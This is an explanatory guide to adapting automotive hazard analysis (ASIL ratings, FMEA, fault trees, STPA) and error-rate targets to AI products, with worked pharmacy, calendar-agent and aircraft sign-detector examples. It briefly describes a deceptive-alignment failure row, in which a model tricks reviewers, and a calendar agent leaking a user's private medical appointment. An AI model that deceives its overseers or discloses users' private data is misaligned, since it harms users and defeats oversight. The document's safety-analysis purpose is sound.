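A hazard's rank greatly affects how much development work it requires. The standard recommends deliberately injecting faults to test software at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at D (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017, *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*). Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort.

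### The missed emergency

The same steps apply to the pharmacy assistant. In this illustration, it handles 200,000 conversations a month, and one in 2,000 describes a medical emergency. The hazardous event is that the assistant answers an emergency as though it were a routine question, so the patient does not call for help.

The patient could die, so severity is S3. A patient who accepts the assistant's answer has no reason to do anything else, so controllability is C3. ISO 26262 lets engineers rate exposure by the share of operating time a situation takes up instead of by its frequency. Emergencies make up 0.05 per cent of conversations, which is below the 1 per cent limit for E2. The three ratings add up to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which is ASIL B. An electric car that loses power at very high speed in heavy traffic, on a slippery road with poor visibility, can get the same three ratings.

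ASIL B is a middling rank, and it doesn't reflect how many people are involved. In one of every 2,000 conversations, someone tells the assistant about an emergency. With 200,000 conversations a month, that is about 100 people. If the pharmacy chain grew tenfold, it would be about 1,000 people a month, but the exposure rating would still be E2.

The exposure scale describes one driver's experience in one vehicle. Krisper warns that switching between measuring exposure by frequency and by share of time can change the class entirely, and the assistant is an extreme case. A patient who uses it twice a month would describe an emergency about once in 83 years, which is E1 and gives ASIL A. The service as a whole receives more than three emergencies a day, which looks like E4 and gives ASIL D. A developer could use the same data to defend any of these ranks.

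Car makers also have many customers, and among a million drivers somebody is always in a dangerous situation. But a part that breaks at random endangers only the people in or near that car, and only if a dangerous situation arises while the part is broken. A model error, like a design fault in a car's software, is present in every copy, so any patient who describes an emergency in words that the model misreads is at risk. The number of people exposed deserves more attention for both model errors and software design faults.

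Frequent events cause a related problem because the top class of a frequency scale has no upper limit. Krisper gives an example from the US military's risk matrix. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but each ten-pound spill is worse, so the matrix ranks that leak higher. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. A risk matrix could similarly rank an assistant's slightly harmful advice too low if the assistant gave it in thousands of conversations.

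Some researchers have tried to adapt the method. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that exposure to a language model's errors could mean how often, or how widely, people use the model. That is the right idea for the pharmacy, but the paper's risk matrix covers only the impact of an error and the model's autonomy, so the number of users does not change the result. For automated driving, *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues) proposes a version of HARA built around a numerical norm for risk. Krisper goes furthest and would replace all rating scales with estimated quantities.

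The simplest fix for the pharmacy is to write the number of people exposed next to the rank. Its developer would record "ASIL B, about 100 people a month" and review the entry whenever usage changed. The monthly count would also help the developer set a numerical limit on missed emergencies later.

The rank is only an analogy here, because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and a model error is not a malfunction. The pharmacy's developer can use ASIL B to decide that a missed emergency deserves more effort than a hazard ranked A, but the rank does not come with a list of methods for making a language model recognise emergencies.

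### Harms other than injury

Severity in ISO 26262 means physical injury. Engineers can base it on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash investigators use to grade injuries. If a pharmacy assistant revealed a patient's HIV medication to a relative who shares the account, engineers would rate the event S0 because nobody was physically injured, and would drop it from the analysis.

Khlaaf's severity scale includes such harms. It has four levels and adapts a US military standard.

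| Level | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability |
| Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm; a consequential error affecting many people |
| Major | Injury to a few people, or a consequential error affecting them |
| Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

The scale also covers damage to property and the environment. Unlike the car scale, it takes some account of how many people an error affects. In another of Khlaaf's examples, a worker suffers lasting distress from labeling hateful material for training, so the analysis includes people other than users.

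Krisper criticises FMEA's severity scale for ranking annoyance, loss of function and danger to life on one list from 1 to 10. Khlaaf's scale has a similar weakness because it gives discrimination that may cause mental harm the same rank as a serious error affecting many people, and developers may reasonably disagree with that. The pharmacy could avoid comparing such different harms by keeping the car scale for physical harm and rating psychological and social harm separately. It would then apply the stricter of the two ranks, so that a breach of privacy would still count even if it caused no injury.

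### When the user cannot see the error

Drivers usually notice when a car does something wrong, such as pulling to one side, and can brake or steer in response. The controllability rating reflects this protection, much of which automated driving removes. *SaSeVAL* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that receives no warning of roadworks and does not hand control back to the driver. The driver is not expected to be watching the road, so the analysts rated controllability C3. Combined with exposure E3 and severity S3, this gives ASIL C.

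*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 once a car can drive itself, because the person inside may be unable to take over. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) considers a vehicle with nobody aboard and bases the rating on the surrounding traffic, because people outside the vehicle can still help avoid harm.

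Patients' ability to catch the assistant's mistakes varies widely. Most would notice a refill in someone else's name. They could also reject a refill of a drug their doctor has stopped, unless they have forgotten that it was stopped. Someone in a medical emergency may be frightened, confused or in pain, whereas the car scale assumes a fit, trained driver. A relative or pharmacist might step in, but only if they see the patient or the conversation.

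Otten and colleagues treat controllability as the opposite of autonomy. Their four levels of autonomy range from a model that assists a human who makes all the decisions, to one that proposes actions the human must approve, to one that works under supervision, to one that acts alone. This scale is easy to apply, but it measures whether a person *may* intervene, not whether they would know when to. A patient who taps "confirm" on a refill has formal control over it, but can't use that control to catch the error if the screen doesn't show that the doctor has stopped the drug. The pharmacy's developer should therefore rate controllability by what the patient can see and understand, and by how much time remains to act.

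Krisper points out that a factor with the same value for every risk has no effect on the ranking. If every event is rated C3 for controllability, as may happen in a fully automated car, the order depends only on severity and exposure.

### How consistent the ratings are

Even experienced engineers give different ratings. Khastgir and colleagues distinguish disagreement between experts from changes in one expert's ratings over time. Experts fill gaps in their knowledge with different assumptions. A lower ASIL also saves companies money, and Khastgir and colleagues think this pressure sometimes makes ratings inconsistent.

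The German car industry association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings, which helps to some extent. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, raters still differ even with well-tabulated data, which is a reason to choose the more pessimistic class. No such catalogue can settle severity or controllability, and in the project on the unmanned protective vehicle, both ratings rested entirely on experts' judgement.

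Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for rating severity and controllability, because they consider it too slow and expensive for car makers to have a second team repeat each analysis and challenge the first team's assumptions. They tried the rules in a workshop with functional safety experts from several countries, then revised them. They report that the approach reduced variation in the ratings, but warn that any rule open to interpretation still allows variation. A bad rule could also lead everyone to the same wrong rating, so agreement doesn't prove that a rating is accurate.

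In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 3,000 anonymized HARA cases from industrial car projects. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, as in the example of the surging car. The situations vary in road layout, weather, speed, traffic and the position of other road users.

Certified engineers had produced the original analyses in workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior engineer resolved their disagreements. Both reviewers were checking existing answers, so engineers writing their own analyses would probably agree less often.

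Wu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two tasks. The first was to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. The second was to rate severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL, and to write a safety goal. The models also had to estimate how long the car has to react to the fault before harm occurs. Each model saw three similar solved cases and worked under two sets of instructions, one to give the answer and the other to write out its reasoning first.

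On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored up to 1.00 for naming the people at risk, but at most 0.20 for matching the experts' chain of events. In one case, the car surged on a downhill road and hit a vehicle that had been 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, which affect how easily a driver could have avoided the crash. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores on a sample of 180 outputs correlated strongly with those of certified engineers.

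The ratings were also poor. Wu and colleagues measured them with *macro-F1*, which scores each class on how many of its cases the model finds and how many of its guesses are right, then averages the classes equally, so a model cannot score well just by choosing the most common class. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261 out of 1. Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings, with a best score of 0.216, against 0.318 for exposure and 0.514 for severity.

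A program with a few simple rules did nearly as well. One rule gave S3 to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and others used speed, weather and distance. The program scored 0.171 for the ASIL, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and instructions, and it beat 13 of them for controllability.

Writing out their reasoning generally made the models' ratings worse, often by making them too low. The models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9 per cent of the cases that experts had ranked A to C when they gave no reasoning, and to 41.0 per cent when they wrote it out. For ASIL C, the highest rank in the data, the figure rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. A car maker that followed these ratings would treat serious hazards as ordinary quality problems.

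Errors in the other direction waste effort. In one case a car was already slowing from 40 kilometres an hour at a junction, with a person crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and chose C1, which gave ASIL B. The model's rating was C3, apparently based mainly on how bad a collision would be, and that difference alone raised the rank to ASIL D.

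Other malfunctions might give different results, and stronger models have appeared since the test. On this evidence, the pharmacy's developer could use a language model to suggest situations the team has overlooked, but should leave the ratings to people. Pharmacists know which mistakes patients tend to notice, so they are better suited than software engineers to rate controllability. Two pharmacists could rate each event separately and write down their reasons before comparing answers. If one chose C1 and the other C3, the reasons would show whether they disagreed about patients or had imagined different situations.

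## Trace how each hazard could arise

A hazard's rank determines how much effort engineers should spend on it, but they cannot prevent it until they know what could cause it. The pharmacy assistant might refill a stopped drug because the model misread the prescription record or because the record was out of date. A better model would help only in the first case.

Engineers trace causes in three main ways. They can start from each part and ask what its failure would do, start from the harm and work backwards, or map who controls what and look for unsafe commands.

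### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA can cover the parts of a product or the steps of a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual procedure. For each part, the engineers write down:

1. its function
2. its *failure modes*, the ways the function could go wrong (it may stop, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended)
3. the effect of each failure mode, with a severity score from 1 to 10
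4. the cause, with an occurrence score from 1 (rare) to 10 (frequent)
5. the control that would detect the failure, with a detection score from 1 (very likely to detect it) to 10 (very unlikely)

Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*, or RPN. The engineers start with the highest numbers, propose remedies and score again. For the pharmacy assistant, two rows might look like this, with illustrative scores:

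| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to prescription record | Supplies an outdated record | Refill of a stopped drug | The link copies the record only at night | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |
| Language model | Treats an emergency as a refill request | Patient does not call for help | Training examples lacked indirect descriptions of symptoms | 10 | 4 | 8 | 320 |

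Suppose the developer adds software that compares each refill with the prescription record, and the first detection score drops from 7 to 2. The RPN then falls from 336 to 96.

The outdated record originally ranked above the missed emergency, even though missing an emergency is more likely to kill someone. A developer should therefore review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

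The scores also require a specific design. Becker and colleagues analysed power steering before one existed, so they listed failure modes, effects and causes but did not estimate how often failures would occur or how easily a control would detect them.

FMEA is harder to use when the cause is poorly understood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example row for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. It lists the cause as training that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers, the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The row records a serious concern, but nobody has the data to turn "low but non-zero" into a reliable score.

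Pan and colleagues add a column for signals that a failure is under way. The causes they list include changes to a tool's interface and unclear rules about whom to alert, neither of which would appear in a list of the model's parts.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one harmful event at the top, and engineers work down through its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough. An AND gate means that all of them must happen. For a patient who asks for a refill of a stopped drug, the tree might be:

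- **The patient receives the stopped drug** (AND)
  - The assistant requests the refill (OR)
    - The nightly copy of the record is out of date
    - The model misreads the record
  - The check lets the refill through (OR)
    - The nightly copy of the record is out of date
    - The check is not running

If the causes are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they can add the probabilities as long as they are small. Suppose the copy is out of date in one such request in 1,000, the model misreads the record in two in 1,000, and the check is not running in one in 1,000. The left branch then has a probability of 0.003 and the right branch 0.002, which gives 0.003 × 0.002 = 0.000006, or six in a million.

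That figure is wrong because the outdated copy appears in both branches. When the copy is outdated, the assistant requests the refill and the check approves it, so no second failure is needed. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The correct probability is about 0.001 + (0.002 × 0.001) = 0.001002, which is 167 times as high. The developer missed this in the FMEA because they scored the new check without asking where it got its data. To remove the shared cause, the check has to read the live record instead of the copy.

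Tracing causes can also be worthwhile for low-ranked hazards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The driver must still supervise, so the Qualcomm engineers' HARA gave unintended activation the lowest rank, QM. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 found that unintended activation could still cause severe injury if the perception software wrongly judged a road suitable. The engineers used a cause tree to trace this error to a possible flaw in what the model had learned, and required different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car was within its operational design domain.

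### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's method, STPA, also covers accidents in which every part works. It treats a product as a set of *controllers*, which can be people, programs or organisations. Each controller gives commands and receives feedback. It also has a *process model*, its information about the state of whatever it controls. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the work into four steps:

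1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Find the situations in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could bring this about.

In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities for each command. The controller may not give it, may give it wrongly, may give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or apply it too long.

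Slides from IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, recommend that each entry name the controller, the command, whether the controller gave it, and the context. In a typical entry from Becker and colleagues' steering study, the steering control module commands the rear wheels to turn opposite to the front wheels when neither the driver nor another system has asked for steering. The context is essential because the same command helps a driver manoeuvre at low speed.

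### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The example agent resolves scheduling conflicts in a calendar. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email.

A user books a noon appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the medical appointment in its notification email to colleagues. The calendar listed the right events, the meeting moved to the agreed time and the email tool sent the message it received, so the disclosure happened without anything breaking.

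Doshi and colleagues begin with the stakeholders, who are the user (direct) and the other people at the meeting (indirect). The analysts ask what each group values and define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely communication, so another loss is late notice of a change. Losses in STPA need not be injuries, so the method covers a privacy breach that a HARA would rate S0 and drop.

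For each loss, the analysts next identify which behaviour could cause it, such as putting private details in an email. They then decide which losses are important enough to address.

This adaptation goes from losses to harmful behaviour without examining each command in the four ways described above. In a note for JASA, a Japanese embedded systems association, 向山 (2025) warns that analysts who skip that step may look at the system from too few angles and leave large gaps. For the agent's email command, the missing step could look like this (the table is an illustration and does not come from Doshi and colleagues):

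| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves a meeting and tells nobody |
| Given wrongly | The email includes details of the user's medical appointment |
| Given at the wrong time | The email arrives after people have set out for the old time |
| Stopped too soon | The agent emails two of the five people attending |

The last step is to find out why each hazard could arise. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes to check, including a wrong process model, missing or late feedback, and conflicting commands from another controller. In the medical appointment example, the agent might lack information about who may see the appointment. The user might also get no useful feedback, because a question about the new meeting time does not show what the email will contain.

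### From requirements to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from their analysis. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify the other attendees.

A language model may usually follow such instructions, but software cannot verify whether a detail is "essential". Doshi and colleagues therefore turn the requirements into rules about data and tool calls:

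- All details of an event are private from people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- Directly after every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee.

The first rule lets Bob see the title of his own meeting but not the medical appointment. Together, the two rules address all four rows of the table above. Neither rule addresses changing an event, the agent's other risky command, although Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event. A full analysis would examine that command in the same way.

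They then sort what the agent may do into four tiers:

| Tier | Rule for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data must not reach the email tool |
| Require | After each change, the agent emails every attendee once |
| Allow | The first notification to each attendee needs no approval |
| Ask the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Separate software should check each tool call before it runs, so the agent cannot bypass the rules. It should ask the user only when a real loss is possible, since people tire of approval requests.

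The first rule is difficult to enforce because every tool result enters the model's context (the text it works from) and can influence everything it writes afterwards. A strict policy that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events would also stop the notifications that the second rule requires, because the agent normally has to list events to find a conflict. It would be better to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, as Doshi and colleagues also suggest.

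The software also needs a way to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool would need labels for what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. If the presence of personal information were labeled "unsure", the software would prompt the user.

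To test the idea, they described the agent, tools and labels in Alloy, a logical modelling language. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set length, for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

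This result applies only to the Alloy model and to sequences within the length limit. It also depends on correct labels, because the rules would let a medical appointment through if it were labeled "public". Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's tool calls, found an efficient way for developers to write the labels, or tested the process on real tools and workflows.

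Other researchers have built some of these pieces. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes Fides, which tracks confidentiality labels and enforces rules on them, and AgentSpec, which enforces custom rules while an agent runs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes Progent, which can use a language model to draft rules from a user's request. Enforcement therefore seems feasible, and the harder problem is getting the rules and labels right. A hazard analysis helps with the rules because it shows developers which loss each rule is meant to prevent.

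### When the whole system is one model

The calendar agent has distinct tools, and software can check the data passing between them. An end-to-end driving system has fewer points where software can make such checks, because a single trained model turns camera images into a planned path. In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) identify three problems with using FMEA and fault trees on such a model. Both methods treat a part as either working or failed, but a model's errors vary in degree. Both need traceable causes, which are hard to find among millions of interacting parameters. Both also assume stable behaviour, but the model's behaviour depends on earlier inputs and on the surroundings.

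Pitale and colleagues divide the model into blocks, such as the one that compresses the images and the one that plans the path, whereas an ordinary fault tree would show the whole model as a single box. They also match traditional FMEA guide words to AI failures. For example, "incorrect value" can mean detecting a pedestrian who does not exist. This analysis requires detailed knowledge of the model's architecture, which the pharmacy's developer would probably lack if it used another company's model.

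The researchers tried the approach on a reference design assembled from published driving models. Experts scored eight failure modes, then scored them again with safeguards added.

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN | RPN with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary obstacles caused by reduced numerical precision | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Wrong prediction of other road users' movements | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
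| New kinds of road user, such as e-scooters, missing from the training data | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Imaginary obstacles caused by limited training data | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 54 |
| Road edges missed because of reduced numerical precision | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Misunderstood text commands | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Corrupted training data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

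The list is useful for finding weak points, but the numbers are less trustworthy. All four failures with the maximum severity are in the bottom half. The safeguards lower only the detection scores, which all fall to 1, the best possible. Pitale and colleagues report no tests showing that the safeguards detect failures that well. Some safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, would mainly make a failure rarer, so the occurrence score should have changed instead.

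The fault tree is more informative about the design. One safeguard estimates how uncertain the model is, and another rejects paths that break the laws of physics. With these in place, some accidents that a single failure could have caused now require at least two. As with the pharmacy's outdated record, this helps only if the same unusual scene does not cause both the model and its safeguard to fail.

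### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. On car ferries in Washington state, the devices worked as designed, but the ferry's motion set them off, and the cars could not leave until tow trucks removed them.

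The Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but had left them out of the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and repeats her view that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Its examples include a May 2016 crash in which a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance on hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had not been designed to identify a crossing truck. Better truck detection would have solved only part of the problem, because the Board also found that the design let the driver rely too much on the automation and stop paying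 attention for long periods.

Unreliable parts can also be acceptable if something else prevents the harm. If a pharmacist carefully reviewed every refill, the pharmacy assistant could propose many wrong ones without injuring anyone. The developer could therefore learn little about patient safety from the model's error rate alone.

Analysing individual parts is still useful. In the BMW recall, a broken sensor channel could move the steering wheel. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft battery failure in 2013, also began with a failed part. The malfunction cut power to the system that should have removed the smoke, so analysts needed to study both the battery and its connection to that system. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Dobbe discusses in a summary of the chapter, involved faulty sensors as well as badly designed automation and management failures.

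Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and little independent evidence exists for AI products. In a 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on an AI image generator. They interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied each method to the preparation of training data, the integration of the model into a product, and an artist's use of it.

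| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe commands found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integrating the model | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but neither list was exhaustive and the two kinds of entry are not equivalent. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, including words used mainly by particular social groups. STPA also showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late. The same researcher led all six analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced another. The study provides stronger evidence that the methods complement each other than that one finds more problems than the other.

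### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what could go wrong. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, recommend FMEA when a system could be unreliable but still safe, and STPA when it could be reliable but unsafe. When it could be both unreliable and unsafe, analysts can use STPA, fault trees or a version of FMEA that ranks failures by how critical they are.

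In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI coding agents at a generic AI company. They rejected fault trees because people could lose control gradually, with no clear triggering event, and FMEA because it focuses on individual parts. They used STPA with two related methods, one of which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can gradually weaken safeguards.

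An organisation's experience matters too. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees thought FMEA and STPA would both give their work a useful structure. Many already knew processes like FMEA, but STPA would need more training and more cooperation between teams. They also doubted that either method would work well for a model with no defined use, which is another reason to set the limits of use first.

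The developer of the pharmacy assistant should do STPA first, while it can still change who approves a refill and what information that person sees. The engineers who maintain the record link and the refill software can then do an FMEA of their own parts. Fault trees take more effort for each harm, so the developer could reserve them for the worst few, mainly to find causes that defeat several safeguards at once.

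### Signs of a poor analysis

Carlucci and colleagues point out that STPA requires judgement about where a system ends and what counts as a controller, so careful analysts can reach different results. Analysts should write those judgements down so that others can challenge them. If they drop an unsafe command because they believe it could never happen, 向山 advises recording the reason.

Requirements that nobody can test are a clearer warning. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the system should be safe". It reports untestable requirements and other faults, including references to standards that do not exist, in analyses drafted by language models. The paper's tool creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the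 model from silently skipping a combination, but it could still give a bad explanation.

Scores need similar scrutiny. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that language models estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people must check the estimates. People also make mistakes with the scales. Rismani and colleagues' 2022 paper printed the detection scale backwards, which would give easily detected failures a higher RPN than hidden ones. Their 2023 paper prints it correctly.

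An analysis is also unfinished if it ends at "hallucination" or "human error", because the developer can't tell from either one what to change. If the pharmacy assistant gives a wrong dose, the developer needs to know whether the patient used an old brand name, the drug database lacked an entry, or the model ignored a correct entry.

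## Set an acceptable error rate and test for it

After the pharmacy's developer has traced the causes of missed emergencies and removed some of them, the assistant will still miss one occasionally. The developer has to decide how rare misses must be before patients can use the product, then test whether the assistant meets that limit. Car makers set such limits for hardware but mostly not for software, and a trained model isn't clearly either one.

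### Rates for hardware, methods for software

ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for car hardware at the higher ranks. For ASIL D, it is fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers take the failure rate of each part from databases and past experience, combine the rates in a fault tree and compare the total with the target. A million cars that each run for 8,000 hours could still have up to 80 such failures between them under this target.

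Software has no target error rate, so the ASIL instead determines which methods its developers must use, such as automated code analysis and tests that run every line. Engineers rely on methods that worked in past projects because they have no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Pai notes that aviation takes the same approach.

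Requiring certain methods is not enough for a trained model. Under ISO 26262, developers should fix every error they find, but BMW's engineers think this cannot work for a system that interprets camera images. If the system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, intensive testing will always find cases where it fails. ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't vary its methods with the ASIL, so developers can't tell from a high ASIL what extra work a model needs.

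An error rate alone is not enough either, because it does not identify the causes of errors. The model should therefore have both a numerical limit on its harmful errors and required methods for its training data and the software around it. Pai expects aviation regulators to demand both.

### From acceptable harm to an error rate

BMW's engineers start with the harm human drivers cause. In their example, which uses illustrative figures, people driving in traffic jams cause 10 deaths per billion hours. The automated car must do better by some margin, and the engineers divide the remaining risk among the dangerous situations the car could meet.

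In one of these situations, a vehicle has stopped partly in the lane and the car in front steers around it. This happens once in 50 hours. If the automated car did not react it would always crash, and one crash in ten would kill someone. The engineers allow this situation one death in a billion hours, so

0.02 per hour × P(no reaction) × 1 × 0.1 = 0.000000001 per hour

and the car may fail to react at most 5 times in 10 million.

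This event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The pharmacy's missed emergency has the same ratings, but its acceptable error rate can be quite different. The developer has to work out that rate from how often emergencies occur and how often a missed one does harm.

The assistant receives about 100 emergencies a month. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the patients with a missed emergency would wait instead of calling for help, and that one in five of those would die or suffer lasting harm. If the assistant missed 1 emergency in 1,000, it would seriously harm 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 patients a month, or about one patient every eight years. If the chain grew tenfold, the same miss rate would harm one patient every ten months. A limit acceptable at launch may therefore need to become stricter as the product spreads.

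Whether one patient in eight years is acceptable depends partly on what patients would do without the assistant. If they would phone the pharmacy, the developer could measure how often staff miss an emergency on those calls and require the assistant to do clearly better. BMW's comparison with human drivers takes the same approach.

The limit can be looser when somebody, such as a pharmacist who reviews each refill, is likely to catch the error. BMW's engineers suggest that one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable for a lane-keeping system whose steering force is too weak to overpower the driver.

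### A target for a sign detector

Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft shows how to turn a limit for a whole function into a limit for the model inside it. The pilot watches for "No Entry" signs anyway, so a missing alert counts as a minor effect. Aviation guidance allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment of the system set the share for the detector's misses at 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, so the target is half that, or 0.0002 per taxi operation.

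The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the detector must find the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard, covering about 66 metres in total. That leaves the detector about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which it examines 12 images. The software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so the alert fails if the detector misses it in 7 or more.

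Pai first assumes that each image is an independent trial with the same miss probability m. The probability that the alert fails is then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · m^i · (1 − m)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses. With m = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047. The other five terms are much smaller and bring the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the target. A detector that misses a sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet the target.

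The number of detections needed is a compromise. Requiring 7 would raise the failure probability to 0.00054, which exceeds the target. Requiring only 5 would lower it to 0.000003, but a few mistaken detections could more easily trigger a false alarm. Pai has not yet included mistaken detections and says his requirements are too optimistic as a result.

He then calculates how many test images engineers need. The alert would just meet its target if m were 0.124, so a detector designed for 0.1 has a margin of 0.024. Pai uses half of this, 0.012, as the largest acceptable gap between the miss rate in the test and the true rate. He accepts a 0.001 probability (δ) that the gap is larger. A general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of images:

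n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393

This bound holds for any distribution of inputs, which makes it pessimistic. With the same figures, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 images. Both are counts of independent images, so 12 frames from one approach count as fewer than 12.

### When the model misses the same thing every time

The 12 images all come from the same 1.2 seconds of taxiing, so whatever hides a sign in one image may hide it in all of them.

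Suppose that the detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 in every image and still misses the others in 10 per cent of images. The probability that the alert fails is then

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.00005) = 0.00105

which is five times the target. The miss rate per image has hardly moved, from 10 to 10.09 per cent.

The test of 26,393 images would not reveal the problem. If each image came from a different approach, about 26 would show a sign that the detector always misses. Those 26 misses would be among about 2,660 in total, and they would change the rate by far less than the test's tolerance of 0.012.

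Pai defends his use of independent trials by arguing that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. His argument doesn't make the limit of 10 per cent per image sufficient, as the example shows, but his requirements also include the limit of 0.0002 for the alert as a whole. To verify that limit, engineers have to test complete approaches and count how many end without an alert.

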